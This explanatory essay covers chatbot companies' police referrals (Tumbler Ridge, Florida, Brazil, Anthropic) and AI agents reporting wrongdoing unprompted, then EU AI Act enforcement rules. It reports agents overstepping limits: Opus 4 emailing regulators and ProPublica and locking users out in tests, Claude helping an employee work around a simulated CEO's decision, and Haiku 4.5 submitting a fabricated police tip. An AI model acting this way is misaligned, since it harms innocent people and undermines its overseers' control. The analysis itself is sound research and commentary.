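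A referral is a decision by a company's staff to pass a user's data to the police or another authority without being asked. An AI agent that contacts the authorities by itself raises different problems.

### From a flagged message to a referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company handles possible violence. Software first scans what users write and how they behave. Some of it classifies text, some analyzes what a conversation means, and some compares files with known illegal ones.

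Trained staff then read the flagged message and the surrounding conversation, and look for any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, send it for closer review or decide that the user broke the rules. For a serious breach, OpenAI closes all of the user's accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal.

Staff investigate a small share of cases more deeply, assessing the risk against set criteria, and may consult mental health and behavioural experts. If they find an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police. When the risk is suicide, ChatGPT instead directs the person to a helpline and, in rare cases, OpenAI alerts a teenager's parents.

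The police therefore never hear about most people OpenAI bans for violent content. Users can appeal a ban, but the policy mentions no appeal against a referral. An appeal would be of little use once officers had arrived, so a user whom OpenAI has misunderstood has to convince the police instead.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. Van Rootselaar had described gun violence to ChatGPT. About a dozen employees reviewed the messages, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap*, Van Dort's article for a University of Minnesota law journal. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police.

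On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, shot her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five children aged 12 and 13 at her former school before killing herself, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 other people were injured.

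Two weeks later Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" in June (O'Leary, 2026). The company had since made its criteria more flexible, because a dangerous user may never mention a target, a weapon or a date. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account.

The letter suggests that OpenAI changed the criteria some months before it was written, and so perhaps before the shooting. If so, the company could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned, but the letter doesn't mention any such check. A company that loosens its criteria should review the cases it narrowly decided not to refer, since those decisions are the most likely to change.

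The ban didn't keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT either. After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account. Banning someone without reporting them to the police can be a poor compromise, because the user learns that the company is watching while the police still know nothing.

It is much less clear that a referral would have prevented the killings. The police would have had eight months to act, but what she wrote in June may not have been a crime. British Columbia's attorney general says OpenAI has refused to share the chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*), but a lawsuit described in Global News' *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter* gives details of her conversations. If the headline allegation is right, part of what reviewers needed to interpret was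 fiction, which many harmless people also ask for.

British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California in September. Citing whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, the province alleges that safety staff recommended calling the police but Altman and other leaders overruled them. By then, claims from survivors and other plaintiffs had brought the total over the Tumbler Ridge shooting to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*.

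### Two hundred referrals and 126,597 reports

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company did not say which countries received the referrals, how many led to an arrest or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including any of this information.

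Two hundred is tiny for a company with hundreds of millions of users, but quite large compared with how often governments ask OpenAI for what users have written. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. Unless those requests have since risen sharply, OpenAI now volunteers information about users more often than the authorities ask to see their chats. No judge reviews a referral, although American police normally need a judge's warrant to demand the content of someone's messages.

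OpenAI filed 126,597 reports of child sexual abuse in the same six months, roughly 300 times as many per quarter as its threat referrals.

| | Child sexual abuse material | Threats of violence |
|---|---|---|
| US law | Company must report what it knows about | Company may report in an emergency |
| Who receives the report | National Center for Missing & Exploited Children | Police or the FBI |
| OpenAI's latest count | 126,597 in six months | Over 200 in three months |

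The law explains part of the gap. A company that learns of child exploitation material must report it to the national center as soon as reasonably possible, and a large company can be fined up to $850,000 for failing to do so. For threats, the Stored Communications Act permits disclosure but does not require it. The act generally bans companies from giving customers' messages to the government, but makes an exception when a company believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires it. Van Dort concludes that OpenAI's silence about Van Rootselaar did not break Canadian law and would not have broken American law.

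The evidence also differs. An image of child abuse is illegal whatever the user meant by it, and software can often match it to a known file, while a message such as "I'm going to kill him" could be a threat, a joke or a line from a play. The child-safety total overstates the number of people involved, because OpenAI may file several reports about the same user or the same image.

### A guilty plea in Florida, 54 days' detention in Brazil

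In March 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida began telling ChatGPT about a breakup. His messages turned into threats to rape and murder his former girlfriend and then kill himself, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), citing USA Today. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and in May federal agents gave the county sheriff two months of his chats. An officer who read them thought they showed rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting.

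Deputies then visited the woman, who had saved screenshots of threatening messages he had sent her directly. They arrested him that month. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation with no prison time. He had told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but his lawyer said he owned none, according to 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*. The same article dates his threat to kill her "by the end of this month" to March, which would mean his deadline passed weeks before the sheriff's office received the chats.

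The Brazilian case is less settled. OpenAI told the FBI about a 36-year-old farmer who had allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers, and the FBI told Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

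The Florida police file also lacked ChatGPT's replies. If someone were writing a crime story with ChatGPT, and it asked after each scene what the killer does next, the user's answers would look like a plan without those questions. The missing replies mattered less in Florida because the woman's screenshots showed that the man was threatening a real person. Rijo mentions no comparable evidence in the Brazilian case, though investigators may have some.

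OpenAI's own reviewers see the surrounding conversation, so the police and the accused should get at least as much. Leaving out ChatGPT's replies does little to protect the user's privacy, since the user's own words are the sensitive part. Leaving them out could also protect the company, because the replies might show that ChatGPT encouraged the user.

OpenAI linked to a report of the farmer's arrest to support its statement that referrals help to disrupt violent plots. If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life. But the farmer is still contesting his arrest, so it does not prove that there was a plot.

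### Anthropic's referrals

Police records reveal more detail about Anthropic's referrals than OpenAI has published about its own. The San Francisco Standard, a local news site, found that Anthropic had made at least nine reports to the city's police in 2026 about threats to its staff and offices, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026). Five of the threats came from conversations with its chatbot, Claude, or its customer support service. In all five, Anthropic gave the police identifying details, such as names and billing addresses, even when its security staff doubted the threat.

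On 29 July, a user wrote that they would take 20 pounds of explosives to Anthropic's headquarters that afternoon. The company told the police the next day. No attack had taken place by then, and the analyst who spoke to officers did not consider the threat credible. In August, a user told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. He wrote this on a Friday, and the company reported it the following Tuesday (Brinsa, 2026, *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*). He later said he had been joking.

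These delays are hard to justify. A report one or four days later could easily have come too late if the company thought an attack was likely, and it had a weaker reason to give the police the user's identity if it thought an attack was unlikely. One employee said the company wanted the August threat documented, which is understandable but a different purpose from preventing an emergency.

Most businesses would call the police about a bomb threat, and Anthropic's staff deserve the same protection as any other company's. But a company that decides which threats to report may be quicker to report threats against itself than threats against a stranger. The San Francisco records can't show whether Anthropic does this, because that city's police would receive most of the reports about its offices there.

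Anthropic has also reported at least one threat against somebody else. In September a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the county sheriff's office, then wrote the next day that she had a new gun. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that software flagged the messages, a review team read them, and the company told the police. Prosecutors charged her with a felony. The sheriff said she told investigators that she used AI like a diary.

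Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to share data to prevent serious harm "to any person or to property". This is broader than the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act, which doesn't mention property. Brinsa objects that the company's policies set out what it may do but not who decides, how quickly, or how serious a threat must be.

### The therapist's duty to warn

The closest legal precedent concerns therapists. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him and let him go, nobody warned Tarasoff, and two months later he killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court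 ruled that a therapist who recognises, or should recognise, that a patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

Like a therapist, a chatbot company may be the only one that knows about a threat, because people tell ChatGPT things they tell nobody else. If a therapist has to break a patient's confidence to save a life, it is hard to see why a company that never promised the same confidentiality should stay silent.

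A therapist who hears a threat knows the patient and can ask what they meant, see them again the next day or have them admitted to hospital. A company's reviewer reads a stranger's words, often without knowing whether they come from a novel. The therapist also hears the threat while treating the patient, whereas the company finds it by scanning the conversations of hundreds of millions of people, nearly all of whom threaten nobody.

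The case also shows the risk of relying on referrals to the police. Poddar's psychologist contacted the police, which is all that OpenAI promises to do in its policy, but Poddar still killed Tarasoff. In Florida, by contrast, deputies visited the woman the analyst had threatened. A company that knows who the target is should make sure the police have that person's name and know how urgent the threat is.

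A duty to warn might even lead to more deaths if it stops dangerous people from confiding in anyone. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states before and after they adopted such duties and estimated that mandatory ones increased homicides by about 5%. This is one study, and states that adopted a duty may have differed in other ways. Still, the same could happen with chatbots, because users can switch to a model on their own computer that no company monitors.

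### Whether a lower threshold helps

Would-be killers are so rare among chatbot users that most referrals will concern people who were never going to attack anyone, however careful the reviewers are. Lowering the threshold for referral can still be worthwhile, but the only way to tell is to examine the additional referrals it produces.

Suppose a strict threshold produces 50 referrals a quarter, four of them about people who would otherwise have attacked someone, and a looser one produces 200, five of them about such people. The looser threshold stops one more attack, but it also reports to the police 149 more people who would not have attacked anyone. The company could truthfully announce that one referral in 40 had stopped an attack, but the public couldn't tell from that average that the 150 additional referrals had stopped only one.

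If that attacker would have killed eight people, 149 short and polite visits seem justified. Holding all 149 people for 54 days, as Brazil held the farmer, would add up to about 22 years in custody. The right threshold therefore depends on what the police do with a referral. In South Korea, a man threatened Anthropic in a conversation with Claude, and officers who visited him found nothing dangerous, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police*. A visit like that can still be frightening, and OpenAI has pointed out the risk of sending officers to people who may have broken no law.

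More explicit threats are not necessarily more dangerous. The user who threatened Anthropic's headquarters in July named a target, a weapon and a time, but the company's analyst did not believe the threat. Van Rootselaar's messages apparently lacked some of those details. OpenAI was probably right to give such details less weight, but its reviewers now have to rely more on their own judgment, which is harder for outsiders to check.

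OpenAI could help to settle this in its first safety report by dividing the referrals into those that met the old criteria and those that met only the new ones. For each group, it could publish how often the police found a weapon, brought charges or took no action. OpenAI would need the police to share these outcomes, but without them it can't know whether its threshold is right.

Companies can also respond without involving the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI plans to have ChatGPT answer more cautiously when recent chats show warning signs and to let it end conversations that fixate on violence. If ChatGPT does this by mistake, the user loses an answer, so the threshold can be much lower than for a police referral.

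### Canadian, European and American law

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026. It would require chatbot companies to have protocols for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). Companies would also have to describe any procedures they have for alerting the police to serious risks and publish how often they use them, the law firm McCarthy Tétrault explains. A new regulator could issue guidance on when to contact the police, and fines could reach 5% of a company's worldwide revenue, according to GALA, a network of advertising lawyers.

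Publishing the number of referrals would improve on OpenAI's single figure, even if the bill left the threshold to companies and the regulator. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026).

The opposite criticism is that companies will report too much. JCCF's *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, from a Canadian civil liberties group, warns that vague duties backed by large fines will push companies towards excessive caution. This seems likely if a company can be fined for failing to report a killer but not for wrongly reporting a novelist. The regulator could reduce this pressure by also penalising careless reports. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's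 effects on constitutional rights, lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights at stake.

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to promptly inform the authorities when they find content suggesting a serious threat to someone's life or safety. The rule was written for services that store or publish what users post, so it is less clear how it applies to a private conversation with a chatbot.

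Van Dort proposes that the United States require AI companies to report serious threats to a tipline, a duty modelled on the one for child exploitation. Independent experts would decide which reports the police should see. They could apply one standard to every company and would have no reason to protect any of them. Even if the tipline received as many reports as OpenAI now files about child abuse, about 14 full-time reviewers could spend five minutes on each report, and about 340 could spend two hours on each.

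The main drawback would be a loss of privacy, because companies would send the tipline many more private conversations. The tipline could limit this by receiving them without names and asking for a user's identity only after an expert had judged the threat credible. Congress would also have to be careful about requiring companies to look for threats, because courts could then treat the scanning as a government search, which the US Constitution restricts. The child exploitation law doesn't require companies to search.

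American courts may set a standard before Congress does. British Columbia has asked the federal court in San Francisco for damages and for an order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Separately, a coalition of state and local prosecutors urged OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others on 3 December to strengthen their safeguards against gun violence, according to AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026).

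## When AI agents report wrongdoing on their own initiative

In tests, AI agents have reported apparent fraud to regulators and journalists without anyone asking them to. Such agents might one day expose crimes that no human noticed or dared to report, but nobody knows how often they would accuse innocent people. Until researchers have measured that, an agent that finds signs of a crime should refuse to help with it and alert an office agreed on in advance, rather than email the police.

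An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as email or a company's files, to carry out a task. In AI whistleblowing, the agent discloses suspected wrongdoing to a third party, such as a regulator or the company's own compliance office, without its user's instruction. The agent sends the report itself, whereas employees at OpenAI and Anthropic read a chatbot user's conversation before the company refers the user to the police.

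### Claude Opus 4 and the hidden deaths

The behaviour attracted wide attention in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The *System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the model, describes a test in which Opus 4 managed information for an invented pharmaceutical company. While answering a simulated employee's simple question, the model found records of a plan to hide 55 serious adverse events from the FDA, the US drug regulator. Executives also intended to report three deaths as unrelated to the drug and to destroy the original data.

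Before the employee could respond, Opus 4 emailed a summary to the FDA and to the health department's inspector general. It copied in the Securities and Exchange Commission and the news organisation ProPublica, and offered to testify.

The model's system prompt (its standing instructions) told it to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience even when it conflicted with routine procedures, which comes close to an instruction to report wrongdoing. But Anthropic saw similar, somewhat less extreme actions with subtler prompts, so the wording doesn't fully explain the behavior. In some scenarios the model also locked users out of computer systems.

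Anthropic then used a classifier to search 414 transcripts of automated tests for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested. It found 58 cases for Opus 4, 45 for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 36 for Claude Sonnet 4, released with Opus 4. Not all of these cases were whistleblowing, and the testers had written many of the scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, so the counts don't show how often an agent would report someone in ordinary use.

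### SnitchBench

The developer Theo Browne soon built SnitchBench, which puts models from several companies through a similar test. In *How often do LLMs snitch?*, Willison (2025) describes the set-up. The agent keeps logs for an invented drug company and can send emails. Its instructions say that nobody will monitor its outputs, and they repeat Anthropic's passage about acting boldly. The agent then reads internal documents about a company concealing injuries and deaths in a drug trial. A second model checks the records of each run for attempts to contact the government or the media.

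| Model | Contacted the government | Contacted the media |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 100% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 50% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 100% | 24% |
| Grok 3 mini | 100% | About 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Just under 75% | About 3% |
| Qwen 3 32B | About 45% | 0% |
| o4-mini | Just over 25% | 0% |

Whistleblowing was clearly not limited to Anthropic's models. Willison thinks the result "really boils down to" the passage about acting boldly, since most capable models will follow such an instruction if they have an email tool and documents that plainly describe a crime. That probably explains most of the result. But all the rates in the table come from runs with that passage, so we can't tell from them how often models would report wrongdoing without it.

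Willison also ran a version of the test that gave each model all four documents at once. Opus 4 wrote to the FDA and the health department, while OpenAI's o4-mini wrote only to the chief compliance officer and general counsel of the company in the test. SnitchBench doesn't count internal reports, so it scores o4-mini's response, arguably the best one, the same as doing nothing.

The two emails also gave different figures. Opus 4 reported at least 102 serious adverse events and at least 12 deaths, while o4-mini reported 85 events and seven deaths. The documents may have contained running totals from different dates, but an investigator who received both emails could not have known that.

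### Newer models

These models are all more than a year old, and the evidence about their successors consists mostly of descriptions. Anthropic still saw whistleblowing in tests of Claude Opus 4.7, but only when the model worked inside an organisation that was deliberately concealing serious harm. This comes from a passage of the model's system card quoted in *AIs as Whistleblowers*, an essay which argues that AI companies should give their agents reporting channels. Anthropic calls the behaviour unintended and advises against giving these models powerful tools where they may see information that a reasonable person could read as evidence of serious institutional wrongdoing. Following that advice would rule out much of the work companies want agents to do, such as reviewing accounts or safety complaints.

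In research that The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) covered in July, Claude found that a new Anthropic model appeared to have failed a safety test before its launch. A simulated Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, reviewed the evidence and rejected the concern. Claude then helped an employee challenge the apparent cover-up and coached her on how to blow the whistle.

Claude left the final decision to a human in this case, but Anthropic still called its actions "clear misaligned behaviour". This is a fair criticism, because an agent that works around decisions it dislikes is hard to control. But a whistleblower who always accepted the chief executive's decision would be useless when the chief executive was the wrongdoer. Neither account gives a reporting rate, so it isn't clear whether newer models report people more or less often than those of 2025.

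### The false tip to Philadelphia's police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had assigned the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a police tip form. The model's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

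The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description. It asked the police to get in touch but left the contact fields empty. The police later found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it was never sent on for investigation (Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)). Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent the tip, and told the police on 7 October. The department called the delay "unacceptable".

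Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content for its task. The model had no evidence and suspected nobody, so this was not AI whistleblowing, and the case can't show how well an agent judges real signs of a crime or how often it would wrongly accuse someone out of suspicion.

The incident shows that an agent can send the police a statement that reads like a human witness's, and that its developer may not notice for ten weeks. A more detailed tip might not have been marked as spam and might have led detectives to question an innocent person. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world effects of this and similar incidents as minimal. The company has since cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour. This protects the public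 from Anthropic's tests but not from customers' agents, which often need the internet to do their work.

### Why an agent might be the only witness

In an example from *AIs as Whistleblowers*, an AI company asks an agent to improve its training software. The agent opens a permissions file and discovers that someone has given an outside account access to unreleased models. It traces the change to its own user, who has also disabled the security alerts. If the agent raised the problem with its user, it would warn the apparent thief.

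The essay argues that as agents take over more research, fewer employees will know the work well enough to notice misconduct. The same could happen in an accounts department where agents process every invoice. A finance director who once needed help from three clerks to falsify the books, and risked one of them telling someone, could then use software that wouldn't report it. Employees who do notice fraud may also stay silent for fear of losing their careers, which wouldn't deter an agent.

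Humans can still help when they can see what is happening. In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, Purcell, Köbis and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which people could profit at a charity's expense by misreporting dice rolls. Handing the reporting to AI agents did more harm than handing it to humans. But when 300 human observers could pay to flag an unethical instruction and give the gain to the charity, they flagged enough instructions to cancel out the extra harm.

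The observers could see the instructions, but an executive's instructions to an agent may be visible to nobody else. A company could fix that by having people or separate monitoring software read the agents' logs. *AIs as Whistleblowers* accepts that such monitoring might catch most of what an agent would report, but points out that someone could compromise the monitor or the team that runs it.

### How an agent could get it wrong

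An agent often sees documents but not the meetings that explain them. For example, it might notice that someone removed three cases from a safety test with the note "remove flaky tests", meaning tests that fail unpredictably. This could be sabotage, but in the essay's version the agent looks further, finds that two senior engineers approved the change and that better tests replaced the old ones, and files no report. An agent without access to those approvals might accuse the engineers.

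Serious fraud is also rare, so most of an agent's accusations could be false, as with camera flags for rare offences. If 100 of 100,000 companies are hiding a serious crime, agents that report 90% of the guilty companies and 1% of the innocent ones would accuse 90 guilty and 999 innocent companies. Compliance staff might quickly clear up many of the false reports. If the agents wrote to regulators and newspapers instead, almost a thousand innocent companies could face an investigation or bad publicity.

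Agents could also be deceived by faked evidence, and the tests suggest this might be easy to do. The testers invented every memo and death, and most of the models still tried to contact the government. Someone with a grudge could plant a forged memo where a colleague's agent would read it. But the models may have recognised the test documents as fiction and played along, in which case the results are a poor guide to how readily they would report real wrongdoing or how easily they could be fooled.

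The Opus 4 findings also led some customers to trust Anthropic less. VentureBeat quotes the founder of an AI monitoring company, who wrote, "i will never give this model access to my computer". The technology publisher O'Reilly ran an article warning that false positives from whistleblowing models will harm people, especially those who are curious or think differently. If users hide sensitive records from their agents, the agents will see less evidence of real crimes.

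Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. If a model misunderstands an unusual but legal transaction, a regulator might receive 5,000 identical reports and treat them as strong evidence, even though they all come from the same error.

There may be nobody to hold accountable for an AI agent's report, because a court can't punish an agent as it can a human whistleblower who lies. Radical Compliance's *Uh-Oh* asks whether a compliance officer should interview an agent, and whether its message is a report in the usual sense or more like an alert from anti-fraud software. Treating it as an alert is safer, because staff then have to examine the underlying records and give no weight to the accusation itself.

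### Refusing and internal reporting

An agent asked to help with a fraud can, without writing to the FDA, refuse the task and tell the user why, or report the fraud to an office inside the company.

| Response | Who learns of the suspicion | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse and explain | The user | A guilty user gets a warning and can find another way |
| Report internally | Compliance or security staff | They may be unable or unwilling to act against their bosses |
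| Report externally | A regulator, the police or the media | An innocent company may suffer serious harm |

Refusing does the least damage when the agent is wrong, because the user can explain. It can also work when the agent is right. The simulated employee in the Opus 4 test had asked only a loosely related question and may not have known about the hidden deaths. If the agent had told the employee what it found, a human with legal protection and some knowledge of the company could have decided whether to report it.

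Internal reporting is better when the user is the suspect. To avoid warning them, the agent needs to record evidence where the user can't read it, and perhaps to hide its reasoning. *AIs as Whistleblowers* acknowledges that a misaligned agent, one pursuing goals its developers didn't intend, could use the same private space for scheming. The essay therefore proposes keeping the space open to company monitors. This seems essential, but it could also let corrupt managers who control the monitoring read the evidence against them.

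### The reporting ladder

Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, propose formal rules for what an agent may report and to whom. They think agents sometimes have a duty to report severe wrongdoing, but only through authorised channels, not through "random snitching". Reports go first to the company's compliance office, then to an independent auditor and then to a regulator.

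A report counts as protected whistleblowing if it meets six conditions:

1. It reveals something that the agent would normally have to keep secret.
2. It goes through an authorised channel.
3. It accuses the "producer", the organisation that made or deployed the agent.
4. The agent's role or the system gave it access to the information.
5. It alleges significant wrongdoing, makes sense and doesn't conflict with reliable evidence such as logs.
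6. It starts at the compliance office, unless the case is urgent.

If the report passes this screening, the institution replaces the agent's identity with a pseudonym, restricts access to the evidence and opens an investigation. If the compliance office doesn't act within a set time, the case goes to a higher authority. If an agent reveals secrets in a report that fails the screening, the institution treats the disclosure as unauthorised and imposes a sanction.

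The ladder doesn't cover reports about users. Slavkovik and colleagues compare the agent to a doctor, who owes patients confidentiality with a few justified exceptions. They discuss a smart speaker that records people planning a terrorist attack and a smart house that detects a teenager's marijuana smoke. They favour very strong privacy at home but don't say exactly when an agent may breach it, and they want governments to take a position. Treating users separately makes sense, because a person at home has much less power than a company and more to lose from a machine that informs on them.

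### The ladder applied to a falsified drug trial

Opus 4's email would have failed the screening because it went to ProPublica as well as to government agencies, and the ladder does not include journalists. Writing to the FDA could have been acceptable, but only if the FDA was an authorised channel and the case was urgent.

The invented memo was dated 3 November, and the executives planned to destroy the data on 14 November. Suppose the agent found the memo on 4 November and the compliance office had three days to act. If the office did nothing, the agent could go to the auditor on 7 November, a week before the data was due to be destroyed.

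This plan could fail because the board had approved the fraud. A compliance officer who answers to the board might warn the executives, who could then destroy the data early. The rules let an agent skip the compliance office in urgent cases but don't mention cases where the office is compromised. A second exception would help, but the agent would have to judge whom it can trust. A simpler safeguard would be to send the auditor a locked copy of the trial data as soon as the agent files any report. The compliance office could then investigate first without putting the evidence at risk.

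Screening would not detect staged evidence, because a competent forger would make the documents consistent. The auditor would have to compare the company's figures with records from the hospitals that treated the patients, because neither the executives nor a forger inside the company is likely to control those records. The check would also clear the company if an independent panel had good reason to judge the three deaths unrelated to the drug.

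The rules are ambiguous about whether the drug company is a producer. Slavkovik and colleagues first use the word for the organisation that developed the agent, which would make the drug company a user, and the ladder would not cover its secrets. Their formal rules also count the organisation that deployed the agent as a producer. This broader definition makes more sense here, because a company hiding deaths has a much weaker claim to confidentiality than a person at home.

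The paper also leaves open who is liable for a wrongful report. Sanctions have no effect on the software, so they would have to fall on the developer, the company or whoever configured the agent. The pseudonym protects only the agent. Executives looking for the source would probably suspect the employee whose question led the agent to the files, so an investigator should hide that person's identity too.

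Before a company connects an agent to such a ladder, it should test the agent on records from innocent companies as well as guilty ones. SnitchBench's documents describe only a guilty company, so a model that reported every company to the FDA would get the same score as one that reported only guilty ones. A better test would include hundreds of lawful companies whose records look suspicious at first but contain an explanation the agent can find if it checks.

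## What rules have been adopted and proposed for AI enforcement

The strictest rules adopted so far cover live facial recognition, and most of them don't apply to traffic cameras, the most common kind of automated enforcement. In the European Union, police generally need approval from a judge or an independent authority to use live facial recognition to look for a suspect in a crowd. But the EU's AI Act sets no special requirements for cameras that catch drivers holding a phone. American rules vary by state, and hardly any rule sets an error rate at which an agency must stop using a system.

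The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI, puts extra duties on a list of "high-risk" uses and leaves most others alone. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but about a year later nobody had announced any action to enforce them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, which include policing and employment, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which made the change, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments.

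### Which rules a machine may enforce

The Act bans software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime based purely on their profile or personality. It also bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. For example, a haulage firm can use a camera to detect that a driver is falling asleep, but not to report that the driver seems resentful.

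The AI Act's crime-prediction ban still allows some predictive police software. The AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement*, a page of official examples, describes police software that scores how likely a detained young suspect is to reoffend. The Act treats this as high-risk but allows it, because verifiable facts already link the suspect to a crime. Software that predicts where burglaries will happen, without singling anyone out, is neither banned nor high-risk.

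*Annex III*, the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, includes software that monitors workers, reclaims welfare benefits or evaluates the reliability of evidence for the police. But its five policing uses do not include detecting ordinary offences on camera. According to the AI Act Service Desk, software that checks for speeding, red-light running or phone use at the wheel is not high-risk. Neither is software that detects weapons, although armed police handcuffed a teenager in Baltimore County after such software mistook a crisp packet for a gun.

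The Act's definition of AI also excludes programs that only follow rules written by people. It therefore probably wouldn't cover the averaging used in Australia's Robodebt scheme, even though reclaiming benefits is a high-risk purpose under the Act. Similarly, America's proposed Rule 707 probably wouldn't cover Britain's Horizon software. Due-process advocates have good reason to object, since a false debt does the same harm whether a neural network or a spreadsheet calculated it.

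California's 2023 speed-camera law, which governs San Francisco's program, is a better model for traffic enforcement. Cities in the pilot may fine only drivers going at least 11 mph over the limit. Fines start at $50, add no points to the driver's record and are lower for people on low incomes. All three camps can accept most of this. Supporters of wide use get cameras, opponents of perfect enforcement get leniency for small breaches, and due-process advocates get a threshold that elected legislators voted on in public.

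Smith, Michael and Ehsani (2024), in *Ideal Enforcement*, propose principles for traffic law in a future where machines could detect far more offences than police do now. Their concerns include overenforcement and underenforcement. They also consider the safe system approach, which expects people to make mistakes and tries to prevent those mistakes from killing anyone. A city that followed this approach would judge its cameras by the injuries they prevent rather than the share of breaches they punish.

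The paper also covers private enforcement, which could weaken a tolerance like California's. If the state ignores a driver doing 33 mph in a 30 mph zone, the driver may still pay a higher premium if their insurer records the speed. A legislature that wants leniency may have to limit what insurers and employers do with the same data.

Some breaches deserve protection, not just leniency. Von Ungern-Sternberg argues that societies have an interest in legitimate breaches of the law and must not prevent acts such as whistleblowing. This matters most for software that blocks acts outright. A filter that stops employees from emailing confidential files would also stop an employee from emailing them to a regulator as evidence of fraud.

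### Who may authorise enforcement by machine

Live facial recognition is the only use for which the AI Act requires outside approval every time. Police may use it in public places only to search for missing people and certain victims of crime, to prevent an attack or another serious threat to life, or to find suspects of serious crimes listed in the Act. These crimes must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 33*. Member states can refuse to allow any of these uses, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

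Even then, a court or independent authority must approve the use in advance. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 35* allows exceptions for emergencies, but the police must request approval within 24 hours, and must stop and delete the data if they don't get it. They must also assess the effect on people's rights and register the system.

The company that makes software for a high-risk use usually decides whether the software qualifies for an exemption, for example because it performs only a narrow administrative task. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a company cannot escape the duties for high-risk systems just by adding a human reviewer. This is sensible, given evidence that reviewers often miss a machine's mistakes.

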